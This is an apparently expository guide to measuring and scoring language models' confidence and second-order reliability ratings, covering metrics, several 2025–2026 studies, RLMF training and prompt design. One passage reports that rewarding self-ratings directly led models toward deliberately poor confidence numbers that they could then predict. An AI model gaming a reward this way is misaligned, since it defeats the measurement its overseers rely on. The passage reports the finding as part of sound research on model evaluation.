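Most questions that people ask a chatbot have more than two possible answers, so some researchers treat "right" and "wrong" as the two options that d′ and meta-d′ require. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains that this fails because both measures are then calculated from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio stays close to 1 whatever the model does. An earlier version of that study contained this mistake. Dai and Wang's nonstandard M-ratio has a related weakness.

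Dayan's alternative measures how much seeing the confidence reduces our uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. In the 200-answer example, we know beforehand only that 65% of the answers are right, which leaves 0.934 bits of uncertainty, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Once we see the confidence, the remaining uncertainty is 0.722 bits for answers at 95% confidence, 0.971 at 80% and 0.934 at 60%, for a weighted average of 0.839. Confidence therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.934 − 0.839 = 0.095 bits.

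Dayan calls this quantity meta-I. Dividing it by the initial uncertainty gives meta-I2r, which here is 0.095 / 0.934, or about 10%. This calculation does not assume bell curves and works for any kind of answer. Meta-I1r instead divides meta-I by the information that an ideal rater with the same d′ would provide, so it again needs a two-option task. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* applies measures of this kind to people matching faces.

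These measures ignore direction, so a model that was always confident when wrong and doubtful when right would get a perfect score. They also come out too high in small samples. With 200 answers and three confidence levels, confidence reports unrelated to correctness would still appear to provide about 0.007 bits on average. Shuffling the reports many times and subtracting the average result corrects for this. Meta-I2r does not fully correct for ability, because even an ideal rater gets a lower meta-I2r when the task is harder.

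### Confidence on factual questions

Cacioli used meta-I2r to study four small open models: Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, and the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B. Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, at seven levels of randomness, for a total of 224,000 answers. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, so the results may not apply to confidence that a model states when prompted.

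On TriviaQA, meta-I2r ranged from 0.15 for Gemma 2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama 3. All four models' confidence was least informative on science and technology questions. More randomness reduced every model's accuracy, but it hardly changed how informative confidence was for three of them.

AUROC2 reduces a whole curve to one number, so two models can have the same area under curves with different shapes. Cacioli also measured the shape, using a slope: the spread of confidence on wrong answers divided by its spread on right ones. The slope was 0.78 for Mistral and 1.18 for base Llama 3, and the models came in the same order on Natural Questions. For two models with the same AUROC2, a slope below 1 means that very high confidence is an especially good sign of a right answer, which suits a system that publishes only its safest answers. A slope above 1 means that very low confidence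 is an especially good sign of an error, which suits a system that checks only its most doubtful answers.

Cacioli then kept only the half of the answers with the highest confidence. Base Llama 3's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0%, and Gemma 2's from 62.7% to 80.1%. Ranking the four models by accuracy gain gave the same order as ranking them by meta-I2r, with higher scores matching larger gains, but chance alone would produce that match one time in 24. Gemma 2 also had less room to improve, and AUROC2 ranked the models identically, so meta-I2r added nothing to the ranking here.

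The most useful part of the study may be its corrections. In earlier versions, less accurate models appeared to have more informative confidence. That pattern came largely from the grading software, which often rejected right answers inside longer sentences. It rejected 53% of one model's right answers. After Cacioli fixed the software, Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, its meta-I2r fell from 0.33 to 0.21, and it dropped from first place to third. Of the answers the new software still rejects, 18% are right. Every score in this section compares confidence with a grade, so a biased grader can change which model appears best at assessing its own answers.

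### Two other ways to allow for difficulty

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, keep the signal-detection approach by turning multiple-choice questions into two-option ones. They pair the right option with each wrong one and repeat every pair in the opposite order. Their DMC framework estimates ability from the answers, finds the ability that an ideal rater would need to produce the confidence reports, and divides the second by the first. The resulting ratio is very close to the M-ratio.

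GPT-4 scored 0.55, GPT-3.5 scored 0.48 and Llama 2 70B scored 0.32, averaged over three ways of getting confidence. The method affected the score as much as the model did. GPT-3.5 scored 0.32 when it simply stated its confidence, 0.53 when it first listed several guesses, and 0.60 when agreement between its samples was used as the confidence.

Wang and colleagues argue that DMC separates self-assessment from ability because its scores barely change between question sets. This is weak evidence, since a score that always gave the same number wouldn't change either. The scores are also suspiciously stable. GPT-3.5's plain stated confidence scored between 0.319 and 0.328 on all eight sets, varying by less than 2% either way. By comparison, Servajean and Servajean's M-ratios had margins of error of at least about 4%, even with 20,000 trials. Some of the stability may therefore come from the fitting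 procedure.

The other approach estimates the difficulty of each question. In *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical questions to 20 models, each with five prompts. They fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which assigns every test-taker an ability θ and every question a difficulty *b*. The chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)). GPT-5's ability was 1.68, which gives it an 84% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0.

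They then showed each model its answer, asked how likely it was to be wrong, and compared the reply with the Rasch estimate. Their score, the Latent Confidence Alignment Error, uses the logarithm of the stated probabilities, so it heavily penalises near-certainty that the Rasch estimate does not support. GPT-5 scored 1.06 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.13, where lower is better, although their abilities were fairly similar. When the models were told how often the tested models were expected to get each question wrong, Gemini's score fell to 1.59. Asking them to decide whether to reflect first made no significant difference on average.

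Unlike AUROC2, this score measures whether a model's confidence fits what we would expect from its ability and the question's difficulty, not whether it fits the answer the model gave. A strong model that gets an easy question wrong and notices the mistake would therefore score badly. The scale is also hard to interpret. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a model that always reported a 50% chance of error would score 0.69, which is better than any of the seven most able models scored under any condition. It is unsurprising that difficulty information improves the score, since the hint comes from the same responses that set the target.

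### Which score suits which decision

Calibration matters when software weighs the cost of an error against the cost of a check. Suppose that in the 200-answer example an unnoticed error costs 4, a check costs 1, and checks always find the error. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 25%. Based on the stated confidence, the software would check only the 60% group, for a total cost of 216, while checking everything would cost 200. If the confidence were corrected to match each group's actual accuracy, the software would also check the 80% group, and the total cost would fall to 180. AUROC2 is 0.698 with or without the correction, so it doesn't detect the miscalibration.

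| Decision | Score | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Show users a probability, or weigh costs | Brier score with its three parts, and ECE | Fit any correction on one set of answers and test it on another |
| Decide which answers to check first | AUROC2 | Report the number of wrong answers |
| Set a fixed threshold | Share of answers above it, and their error rate | Both change with the mix of questions |
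| Compare self-assessment between models or tasks, with two options | M-ratio, with d′ and AUROC2 | Thousands of trials may be necessary |
| Make the same comparison with open-ended answers | AUROC2 and meta-I2r, on sets with similar accuracy | Neither fully corrects for ability |
| Choose between confidence prompts | AUROC2 and Brier score on the same stored answers | Test the winner on new questions |

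The last case is the easiest because accuracy on the stored answers is the same for both prompts. A difference in AUROC2 therefore cannot come from a difference in ability, and the builder does not need the M-ratio.

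## Writing a prompt that asks how reliable the confidence is

We can score a confidence of 85% by checking whether the answer was right. But if a model replies "70" to "How reliable is your confidence?", we have nothing to check the 70 against until the builder decides what "reliable" refers to. The model may also interpret the question differently each time.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count a model's description of itself as correct when it matches how the model behaves on some set of inputs. A builder should therefore choose the behaviour before writing the prompt. The table gives five options for a model that has just given its answer a confidence of 85%. The suggested wordings need a pilot test.

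| Target | Sample reliability prompt | What makes the reply right |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the outcome | "A right answer counts as 100 and a wrong one as 0. How many points away will your 85 turn out to be?" | The grade of this answer |
| Calibration at that number | "Of all the trivia answers that you give 85% confidence, what percentage are correct?" | The grades of many answers at 85% |
| Match with intrinsic confidence | "If you answered this question 20 more times, how likely is it that between 75% and 95% of the answers would agree with this one?" | Repeated answers to the question |
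| Recurrence | "If I asked for your confidence in this answer again in a new conversation, how likely is it that you would say 80 to 90?" | Repeated confidence reports on the same answer |
| Success rate within a range | "What are the lowest and highest chances of being right that you could defend for this answer?" | The share right over repeated attempts, or over many answers with the same range |

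### What each target can tell a builder

Asking a model how close its confidence will be to the outcome amounts to asking again how likely its answer is to be right. At 85%, the gap is 15 points if the answer is right and 85 points if it is wrong. A model that is consistent with its own 85% should predict a gap of 0.85 × 15 + 0.15 × 85 = 25.5 points, which follows from the 85% alone. If it predicts 40 points instead, it has in effect lowered its confidence to 64%. The gap can also be large when the confidence is as good as possible. The best possible confidence that a fair coin will land heads is 50%, which is always 50 points from the outcome.

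Calibration at a given confidence level is easy to check with enough graded answers. In the 200-answer example from the last section, a model asked how reliable its 95% confidence is should reply 80%. But that reply is the same for every answer at 95%, so it can't show which answers are less reliable. And a developer with enough graded answers to check the reply already knows the figure.

Measuring the match with intrinsic confidence requires only more samples, not graded answers. Its weakness, shared by all faithful calibration, is that a model can consistently give the same wrong answer and faithfully report high confidence in it.

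A prompt that asks whether a confidence number would recur needs to specify what counts as asking again and how far the number may move. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* separates repeating the same prompt from rewording it, and suggests 5 to 100 runs, depending on how much the replies vary. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the confidence question for fixed answers, only 4.0% to 9.1% of the numbers moved by 20 points or more. A model that always predicted a smaller change would therefore be right more than 90% of the time without using any information about itself. A model that reports 95% for everything would also pass any recurrence test. Changing the format is a harder test than rewording, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude from theirs that stated confidence is not a stable property of a model.

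A range is harder to check because a single answer is either right or wrong and has no success rate. For ordinary confidence, Pres and colleagues describe sampling many answers to the same question, grading them, and comparing the stated probability with the share that are right. A builder can check a range against that same share, or pool all the answers given a range of 60% to 85% and see whether the share that are right falls inside it. Either way, the scoring has to penalize wide ranges, since a range of 0% to 100% is never wrong.

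A builder can measure calibration, intrinsic confidence and recurrence directly by grading a log or asking again. Prompting the model for them is useful only if it takes fewer resources than measuring them, or if the aim is to find out how accurately the model can report on itself.

### Using reliability ratings in training

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* gives the most developed example of a reliability prompt. Its method, RLMF, prompts a model to judge whether its stated confidence matches its intrinsic confidence, and uses the accuracy of that judgment as a training signal.

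The model first answers a question, giving a confidence from 0.00 to 1.00 after each sentence. The researchers estimate the intrinsic confidence in each sentence from repeated samples. In a separate query, they show the model the question and its own answer, and ask how confident it is that its expressed confidence matches its "true internal confidence". The reply, also from 0.00 to 1.00, is the predicted faithfulness. The measured faithfulness is the share of sentences whose stated confidence differs from the intrinsic confidence by less than 0.10.

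Suppose a model writes four sentences:

| Sentence | Stated confidence | Intrinsic confidence | Less than 0.10 apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | No |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Yes |

The measured faithfulness is 0.75. The score for the self-rating is

*Z* = 1 − (predicted − measured)²

If the model predicted 0.90, *Z* is 1 − 0.15² = 0.98. If it predicted 0.25, *Z* is 1 − 0.50² = 0.75.

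The prompt does not quite match the measurement, because it mentions neither the 0.10 tolerance nor the share of sentences. A reply of 0.90 could mean that the model's numbers are roughly right. The researchers also tried a more exact version, in which the model ends its answer with a "metascore", its estimate of the proportion of sentences within a stated tolerance. When used for training, this version did no better than the vaguer question and often did worse. But the two versions also differ in where the model gives the rating, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the wording.

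The measured rate of agreement is also noisy. If a model's true rate is exactly 0.85, the rate measured from 20 other samples, the number used in the paper's evaluations, will differ from it by 0.10 or more about a third of the time. These errors come from random sampling, so a model could not predict them even if its stated confidence matched its true rate exactly.

#### How the score changes the training

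In the ordinary reinforcement learning that RLMF builds on, the model writes 32 responses to the same question. Each response gets a reward, and training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. Faithfulness has the largest weight in the reward, and correct answers, factual calibration and the right format also count.

When a response earns more than the average reward for faithfulness, RLMF's only change is to multiply the surplus by 1 + *Z*. A surplus of 0.50 becomes 0.99 if *Z* is 0.98, but only about 0.88 if *Z* is 0.75. Among the more faithful responses, the model therefore learns more from those it judged accurately. An inaccurate self-rating never shrinks the surplus, because of the added 1. RLMF does not adjust the reward for responses with below-average faithfulness.

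The self-rating has limited influence on the multiplier. A model that always predicts 0.50 is never off by more than 0.50, so its *Z* is at least 0.75 and its multiplier is at least 1.75. Perfect self-ratings would only raise the multiplier to 2.

The researchers trained four small open models on 2,000 trivia questions and tested them on ten question sets. The table shows average faithfulness, where 1 is perfect.

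| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RLMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

RLMF scored higher than ordinary training for all four models. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 63%" comes from Qwen3 8B, which ordinary training made slightly worse. For the other three models, the gain was 0.07. These scores should be read with the same caution as MetaFaith's, since a constant confidence of 0.50 could score about 0.75. RLMF scored clearly above that level for all four models. Ordinary training was only slightly above it for two models, matched it for Qwen3 1.7B and fell far below it for Qwen3 8B.

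It is less clear that the self-ratings caused the improvement. Ordinary training often made the models produce malformed text, and RLMF mostly avoided this, so some of the gain may come from more stable training. RLMF also nearly doubles the reward for above-average faithfulness, regardless of the model's self-rating. Replacing *Z* with a constant or shuffling it between responses could have separated the effect of the self-ratings from that of the larger reward, but the researchers report neither test. They tried other formulas for *Z* on Llama 3.1 8B. Penalising the plain difference between predicted and measured faithfulness gave 0.77, raising that difference to the power of ¾ gave 0.62, and taking its square root gave 0.74. The ¾ power did worst even though it lies between the other two, which suggests that chance differences between training runs could be as large as the 0.07 gain.

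#### Whether the models got better at judging themselves

The paper concludes that RLMF improves self-assessment, based on a rise in average *Z* during training for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. It has much less evidence for this than for the improvement in faithfulness.

*Z* can rise even if the model gets no better at judging itself. Suppose a model always predicts a faithfulness of 0.90. Before training, its measured faithfulness is 0.40, so *Z* is 0.75. Training improves its confidence numbers, which raises measured faithfulness to 0.80 and *Z* to 0.99, but the constant rating still doesn't distinguish faithful responses from unfaithful ones. A better test would measure whether the model gives higher ratings to its more faithful responses to questions it has not seen in training. Training rewards the response but not the rating, which comes from a separate query, so any improvement in the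 rating would be a side effect.

Rewarding the rating directly creates a different problem, because a model could give bad confidence numbers on purpose and then correctly predict that they were bad. The researchers saw signs of this when they used *Z* as a reward of its own, unless the reward applied only to responses that were already fairly faithful. With the best cutoff, faithfulness reached 0.83, but the models answered only 22% of questions correctly, compared with 41% under RLMF.

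There is some indirect evidence that the ratings are informative. Before training, the researchers had each model rate from 0 to 100 how well the wording of its answers matched its confidence, and they trained on the questions with the highest and lowest ratings. For Qwen3 8B, this gave a faithfulness of 0.83, compared with 0.76 for training on randomly chosen questions. However, when they trained Llama 3.1 8B only on the highest-rated questions, it became overconfident where its intrinsic confidence was low. We would expect this if the high ratings mostly went to answers the model was sure of, in which case the ratings partly measured first-order confidence.

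### Asking for lower and upper probabilities

Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, ask for a range instead of a rating. They argue that a single probability hides why a model is unsure. A confidence of 50% could come from indifference, as with a fair coin, or from ignorance, as with the village footbridge. They call uncertainty first-order when it comes from the question itself, such as when several answers are right. They call the rest second-order, and the model could reduce it by learning more.

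If the question has no answer options, the model first lists the possible answers. One prompt then asks, for each answer, the most the model would pay for a bet that returns $1 if that answer is right. Another asks for the smallest plausible probability of each answer (the lower probability) and the largest "defensible" one (the upper probability).

Software checks the replies and prompts the model again if they are inconsistent. The betting prices must add up to exactly $1. If a question had only two possible answers and the model priced them at $0.70 and $0.50, buying both bets would cost $1.20 and return $1 whatever happened. The lower probabilities must add up to no more than 1. The upper ones should add up to at least 1, but the software does not enforce this because the score for a whole set of answers uses only the lower ones.

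The following replies would pass:

| Year | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 1930 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1934 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

For a single answer, second-order uncertainty is the width of the range, which is 0.25 for 1932. For the whole question, it is 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities, or 0.30. The checks only test whether the replies are consistent with each other, so a model that gave 1950 a range of 0.90 to 0.95 could pass them too.

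Yang and colleagues tried two other methods. The first collects ordinary probabilities from several models, or several runs of the same model, and uses the lowest and highest as the range. The second asks the model to rate how plausible it is that the answer is right and, separately, that a different answer is right. The two ratings need not add up to 1. Dividing the smaller by the larger gives the uncertainty, so ratings of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.33.

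#### Separating noise from ignorance

To test whether the prompts separate the two kinds of uncertainty, Yang and colleagues built a task in which they could control each one. They gave GPT-5 mini examples of words scrambled by a hidden rule. The rule replaced each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, then rotated the letters by one position. Some of the output letters also switched to lower case at random. The model had to work out the rule and apply it to a new word, and the grading ignored case.

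Using more random lower-case letters added noise that the model could not reduce, while giving it more examples reduced the uncertainty about the rule. Each setting had 25 runs.

| What changed | What stayed fixed | Ordinary confidence | Betting prices | Lower and upper probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a lower-case letter, from 0 to 0.5 | 80 examples | Uncertainty rose | Uncertainty rose | Stayed roughly flat |
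| Number of examples | A 0.25 chance of a lower-case letter | Uncertainty stayed high as errors fell | Not part of this comparison | Uncertainty fell along with the errors |

This is good evidence that a range can contain information that a single confidence number does not, but weaker evidence that the ordinary confidence was wrong. If the model treated capitalization as part of the answer, its uncertainty was justified, because even with perfect knowledge of the rule, the most likely capitalization of a four-letter word would match in every letter only 32% of the time. The ordinary prompt may have looked worse partly because it didn't specify what counted as correct.

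#### Results on real questions

Yang and colleagues then used the ranges to predict errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They drew 200 questions from each of three sets, the multiple-choice MMLU-Pro and the open-ended MAQA and AmbigQA, and repeated each test five times. The table gives AUROCs, and for MAQA and AmbigQA it covers only questions with a single right answer. "Four guesses" is the confidence in the top answer when the model lists four, and "spread over runs" is the range from five ordinary replies.

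| Model and questions | One confidence number | Four guesses | Width of stated range | Spread over runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

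For GPT-5, the width of the range was about as useful as a single confidence number. For Gemini, it was 4 to 5 points better, though on MMLU-Pro most of that gain also appeared when the model just listed four guesses. The betting prices were better than any other method in the comparison for identifying questions with more than one right answer.

These scores show that wide ranges are associated with wrong answers, which is a first-order use of the range. They don't show that the width indicates how far to trust the confidence. Width also depends partly on the level of confidence, since a range around 97% has almost no room above it. To show that width adds information beyond the midpoint, a study would have to compare answers whose ranges have the same midpoint but different widths.

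The ranges can also be tested more directly, against earlier researchers' estimates of how probability should be divided among the possible answers in AmbigQA and MAQA. These estimates are based on how often questions and answers occur together in a large body of text. Wider ranges tended to go with a larger gap between the model's own probabilities and the estimates, and the link was stronger than for ordinary confidence. This is close to what a reliability report should do, although counts from text are only a rough stand-in for the right probabilities.

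### Why a wide range is not a low rating

A wide range and a low reliability rating give different information. Suppose two models both answer 1932 with 85% confidence. One adds a range of 40% to 95%, and the other rates the reliability of its 85% at 20 out of 100. The range estimates the chance that the answer is right, so software can act on it, for example by checking every answer whose lower limit is below 60%. The rating only shows how reliable the second model considers its 85%, so a reader can't tell from it whether a better figure would be 50% or 99%.

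A wide range can also deserve a high rating. For the village footbridge, a model might give a range of 10% to 90% and be right that it can't narrow this down. If a model gives 84% to 86% today and 60% to 62% tomorrow for the same question, its ranges deserve a low rating because they are narrow but not reproducible.

A model that knows its confidence is usually too high should lower it instead of reporting 85% and calling that number unreliable. A low reliability rating makes sense only when the model cannot tell in which direction the number is wrong, or when the question is about something else, such as recurrence. For this reason, no formula turns a rating of 70 into a range 30 points wide. A builder who wants both a rating and a range has to ask for both and score them separately.

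### Practical choices

#### Showing the earlier confidence

The prompt has to include the number the model is rating, or the model may rate a different one. But showing a model its own earlier output can bias it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025) compared models that could see their first answer with models that could not. Seeing the answer made them more confident in it, even though it gave them no new information. Showing a model its earlier "85%" may similarly lead it to rate that number as more reliable, though the experiment did not test reliability ratings.

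How the prompt labels the answer may also affect the reply. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* introduces the answer as one "you previously provided". This could raise the model's confidence, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in answers presented as their own. A neutral label, such as "Proposed answer: 1932. Stated confidence: 85%", reduces this risk, but it also changes the question to one about someone's confidence, which the model can answer without drawing on any information about itself.

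#### Same conversation or a separate one

Asking in the same conversation keeps any visible reasoning that led to the 85%, which could help the model judge the number, but it also gives the model more earlier text to stay consistent with. RLMF used a separate query that contained only the question and the model's answer. A builder can try both methods on the same stored answers. As with the effort rating, each kind of reliability report should be requested in its own copy of the conversation.

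Asking for the reliability rating in the same reply as the answer is riskier, because the model might then give confidence numbers that are easy to rate.

#### One answer or a batch

Reliability makes more sense over many answers, so a prompt can ask about a whole set: "Here are 20 questions with your answers and your confidence in each. How many of the answers are right?" If the confidence numbers average 85%, the expected number of right answers is 17. A reply of 14 implies that those numbers are too high on average. Grading the 20 answers shows which figure was closer.

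The drawback is that this takes many graded answers, since 1,000 give only 50 batches. Models may also not be good at it. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about what they could do, such as whether they could answer a question without an accompanying paragraph. The models' total confidence on a question set was only weakly related to their performance on it. Models that were more confident than others on one set also tended to be more confident on the rest, so the totals seem to reflect a general tendency to say yes. However, the study added up separate judgements, and a model that sees the whole batch might do better.

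Asking a model to compare two answers avoids the need for a scale. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) shows a model two questions and asks which one it is more confident of answering correctly. A reliability version would show two answers with the same confidence, say 85%, and ask which 85% deserves more trust. Because the numbers are equal, the model can't just choose the higher one. It may still choose the answer it now rates as more likely to be right, so the prompt also has to define "trust", for example by saying that the more trustworthy number is the one that would change less if someone asked again.

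#### Telling the model that it is self-aware

The RLMF prompts describe the model as having "high metacognitive sensitivity" and "excellent self-awareness". The best evidence for such descriptions comes from a comparison of six system prompts during ordinary reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1 8B. Before training, the model's faithfulness was 0.60.

| System prompt | Faithfulness after training |
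|---|---|
| Confidence means the chance that the sentence is true | 0.63 |
| Confidence means certainty, whether or not the sentence is true | 0.65 |
| The same, plus a description of the model as highly self-aware | 0.68 |
| The same, plus five labelled confidence bands | 0.72 |
| Self-aware description with six wordier bands | 0.66 |
| No such description, but the rules for the reward | 0.65 |

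The prompt with the self-aware description had a gain of 0.03, which is small given how much the results varied between runs. That prompt also told the model to use the full range of numbers, which could explain the gain by itself. The scores are for first-order confidence after training, so they don't show whether the description improves reliability ratings.

The system prompt for the confidence numbers includes the claim that the model has "perfect privileged access to your internal confidence". Repeating this claim in a reliability prompt could do harm, because a model that believed it should give every number a reliability of 100. It is safer to leave such claims out unless a test on stored answers shows that they make the ratings better at separating good confidence numbers from bad ones.

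#### A starting prompt

If software will decide which answers to check, the range is the best thing to ask for first, because the software can compare the range's lower limit with a threshold. A first version of the prompt could read: "Question: when did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open? Your answer: 1932. Your stated confidence: 85%. Give the lowest and highest chance of being right that you could defend for this answer, as two whole numbers from 0 to 100. A narrow range that turns out wrong is worse than a wide one, but don't make the range wider than necessary."

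Software should reject a reply if the range's lower bound is above its upper bound, and flag it if 85 falls outside the range. A flagged reply can be informative, since it means the model's range is inconsistent with its first number. Testing whether the range predicts anything that the 85% did not requires graded answers.

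## Scoring the answer to the reliability prompt

The right way to score a reliability rating depends on what the prompt asked the model to predict. The table covers the five targets from the last section. All numbers are fractions, and *c* is the first-order confidence. Lower scores are better.

| Target | Score for one reply | Data needed | Simple reply to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the outcome | (predicted gap − actual gap)² | One grade per answer | The gap that *c* implies, 2*c*(1 − *c*) |
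| Calibration at that number | (predicted share right − grade)², averaged over the answers at that confidence | Many graded answers at each confidence level | The share right at that level in an earlier log |
| Match with intrinsic confidence | (predicted chance − result)², where the result is 1 if agreement falls in the stated range and 0 if not | About 20 more samples per question, without grades | How often agreement falls in the range overall |
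| Recurrence | (predicted chance − result)², where the result is 1 if the number recurs and 0 if not | A fresh confidence report on each answer, without grades | How often the number recurs overall |
| Success rate within a range | Interval score, explained below | Several graded attempts per question, or many graded answers per group | A range of fixed width around *c* |

Squared differences reward honest replies, like the training reward that Guo and colleagues used.

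A low score means little unless it is compared with the score for a constant reply. If a model's confidence recurs for 95% of its answers, always replying "95%" scores 0.0475. Ratings that scored 0.040 would reduce that error by about 16%, and this reduction is the figure to report. *Z*, the self-rating score in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, needs the same comparison.

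### Ratings that only repeat the confidence

The simple reply in the first row of the table points to the main trap in scoring reliability. Suppose that *c* is the model's true credence, the probability it would assign after using everything it knows. The model then expects to be right with probability *c*, for a Brier loss of (1 − *c*)², and wrong with probability 1 − *c*, for a loss of *c*². Its expected loss is

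*c*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *c*)*c*² = *c*(1 − *c*)

At 85% confidence this is 0.1275, at 95% it is 0.0475, and at 50% it is 0.25. A program can calculate these numbers without a second prompt. It can calculate the predicted gap too. At 85% the gap is 2 × 0.1275, or the 25.5 points from the last section.

Ratings calculated like this can predict correctness without adding any information to the confidence. In the earlier 200-answer example, the model reported confidence of 95%, 80% or 60%. Calculating reliability as 1 − *c*(1 − *c*) gives ratings of 0.95, 0.84 and 0.76. Answers with higher ratings are right more often and have a lower Brier loss, and the ratings have an AUROC2 of 0.698. The confidence has exactly the same AUROC2 because it puts the answers in the same order. A study that reported only the link between reliability and correctness would miss this match.

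*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) compares a predictor's own estimate of its loss, which is *c*(1 − *c*) for squared error, with the estimate of a separate program trained to predict that loss. It proves that the program can estimate the loss more accurately only if the predictor is miscalibrated in a way that the program can detect.

What is detectable depends on the program's inputs. A program given only *c* can win only if *c* is miscalibrated overall. If it is also given the question, it can win when *c* is too high on some kinds of question and too low on others, even if these errors cancel out. Calibration within many such groups at once is called multicalibration.

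Gollakota and colleagues tested the theory on two sets of banking data, using six types of predictor and four types of program that predicted the predictors' loss. The programs had a clear advantage over poorly calibrated predictors and almost none over well-calibrated ones. The models tested were small conventional ones, not language models, but the proof applies to any source of probabilities for yes-or-no outcomes. If a reliability rating helps predict which answers are right, the first-order confidence is missing information that it could have included.

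An exception is a second judgement based on new information. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital with doctors' notes that the developer of an X-ray model never had. A reliability prompt that includes search results would have a similar advantage, but the builder could also use those results to get a better first-order confidence.

Scoring a predicted loss also fails to detect miscalibration at 50% confidence, where the Brier loss is 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong. A model that predicts a loss of 0.25 therefore gets a perfect score, even if 90% of its "50%" answers are right. The closeness target has the same problem, since the gap is always 50 points. For answers near 50%, it is better to test whether the rating predicts correctness.

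### Testing for added information

Second-order confidence is worth collecting only if it predicts something that *c* does not. The simplest test compares answers with the same stated confidence. Suppose a model gives 200 answers, all at 90% confidence, then rates 100 of them reliable and 100 unreliable. It turns out that 90 of the answers rated reliable are right, compared with 60 of those rated unreliable. The table shows the Brier score as the builder uses more of this information.

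| Information used | Probability assigned | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.90 for every answer | 0.2100 |
| Confidence corrected with graded answers | 0.75 for every answer | 0.1875 |
| Confidence and rating, corrected with graded answers | 0.90 if reliable, 0.60 if unreliable | 0.1650 |

The rating improves the score by 0.1875 − 0.165 = 0.0225. Comparing the last row with the first would give 0.045, twice the rating's contribution, because half of that improvement comes from learning that the model is right only 75% of the time. Learning this requires graded answers but no rating.

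AUROC2 leads to the same conclusion without any correction. The 150 right answers and 50 wrong ones make 7,500 pairs. The right answer has the better rating in 3,600 pairs, and the two ratings tie in 3,300. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC2 of 5,250 / 7,500, or 0.70, with a margin of error of about 0.07. The confidence alone has an AUROC2 of 0.5 because it is the same for every answer.

The example also illustrates the theorem. A confidence of 90% implies an expected loss of 0.09. That confidence was accurate for the reliable answers, whose actual loss is 0.09, but 30 points too high for the unreliable ones, whose loss is 0.33. If the model had reported 90% for the first group and 60% for the second, the expected losses would have been 0.09 and 0.24, both equal to *c*(1 − *c*), and the rating would have added nothing. A builder who finds a useful rating should therefore use it to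 adjust the confidence.

#### Held-out answers

The example calculates the corrected probabilities from the same answers that it scores, which makes the rating look more useful than it is. Even a random rating will split the answers into groups with slightly different accuracies. If it has *k* levels, the average false improvement in the Brier score is (*k* − 1)/*n* × *p*(1 − *p*), where *n* is the number of answers and *p* is the share that are right. With 200 answers, 75% of them right, this is 0.0009 for two levels and 0.0084 for ten. The figure for ten levels is more than a third of the real improvement in the example.

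The remedy is to fit the correction on some questions and score it on others. With confidence that varies between answers, the test looks like this:

1. Split the graded questions into a fitting set and a test set. Keep rewordings of a question and repeated attempts at it in the same set.
2. On the fitting set, train a simple statistical model, such as a logistic regression, to predict whether an answer is right from the confidence, the length of the answer and the difficulty of the question.
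3. Train a second version that also uses the reliability rating.
4. Compare their Brier scores on the test set. Resample whole questions to estimate the margin of error.
5. For each confidence value that the model uses often, calculate the AUROC2 of the rating among the answers with that value.

The last step matters in practice because language models reuse a few numbers so heavily that large groups of answers have identical confidence.

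Researchers need separate results for each model. Meyer and colleagues found that a fixed average of stated confidence and agreement between samples did not transfer reliably from one model to another. A formula that combines confidence with a reliability rating could easily have the same problem.

#### Length and difficulty

Answer length belongs in the comparison because software can measure it without another call to the model. If the 100 answers rated reliable in the example were also the 100 shortest, length alone would bring the Brier score down to 0.165. The rating would then require an extra call without lowering the score any further.

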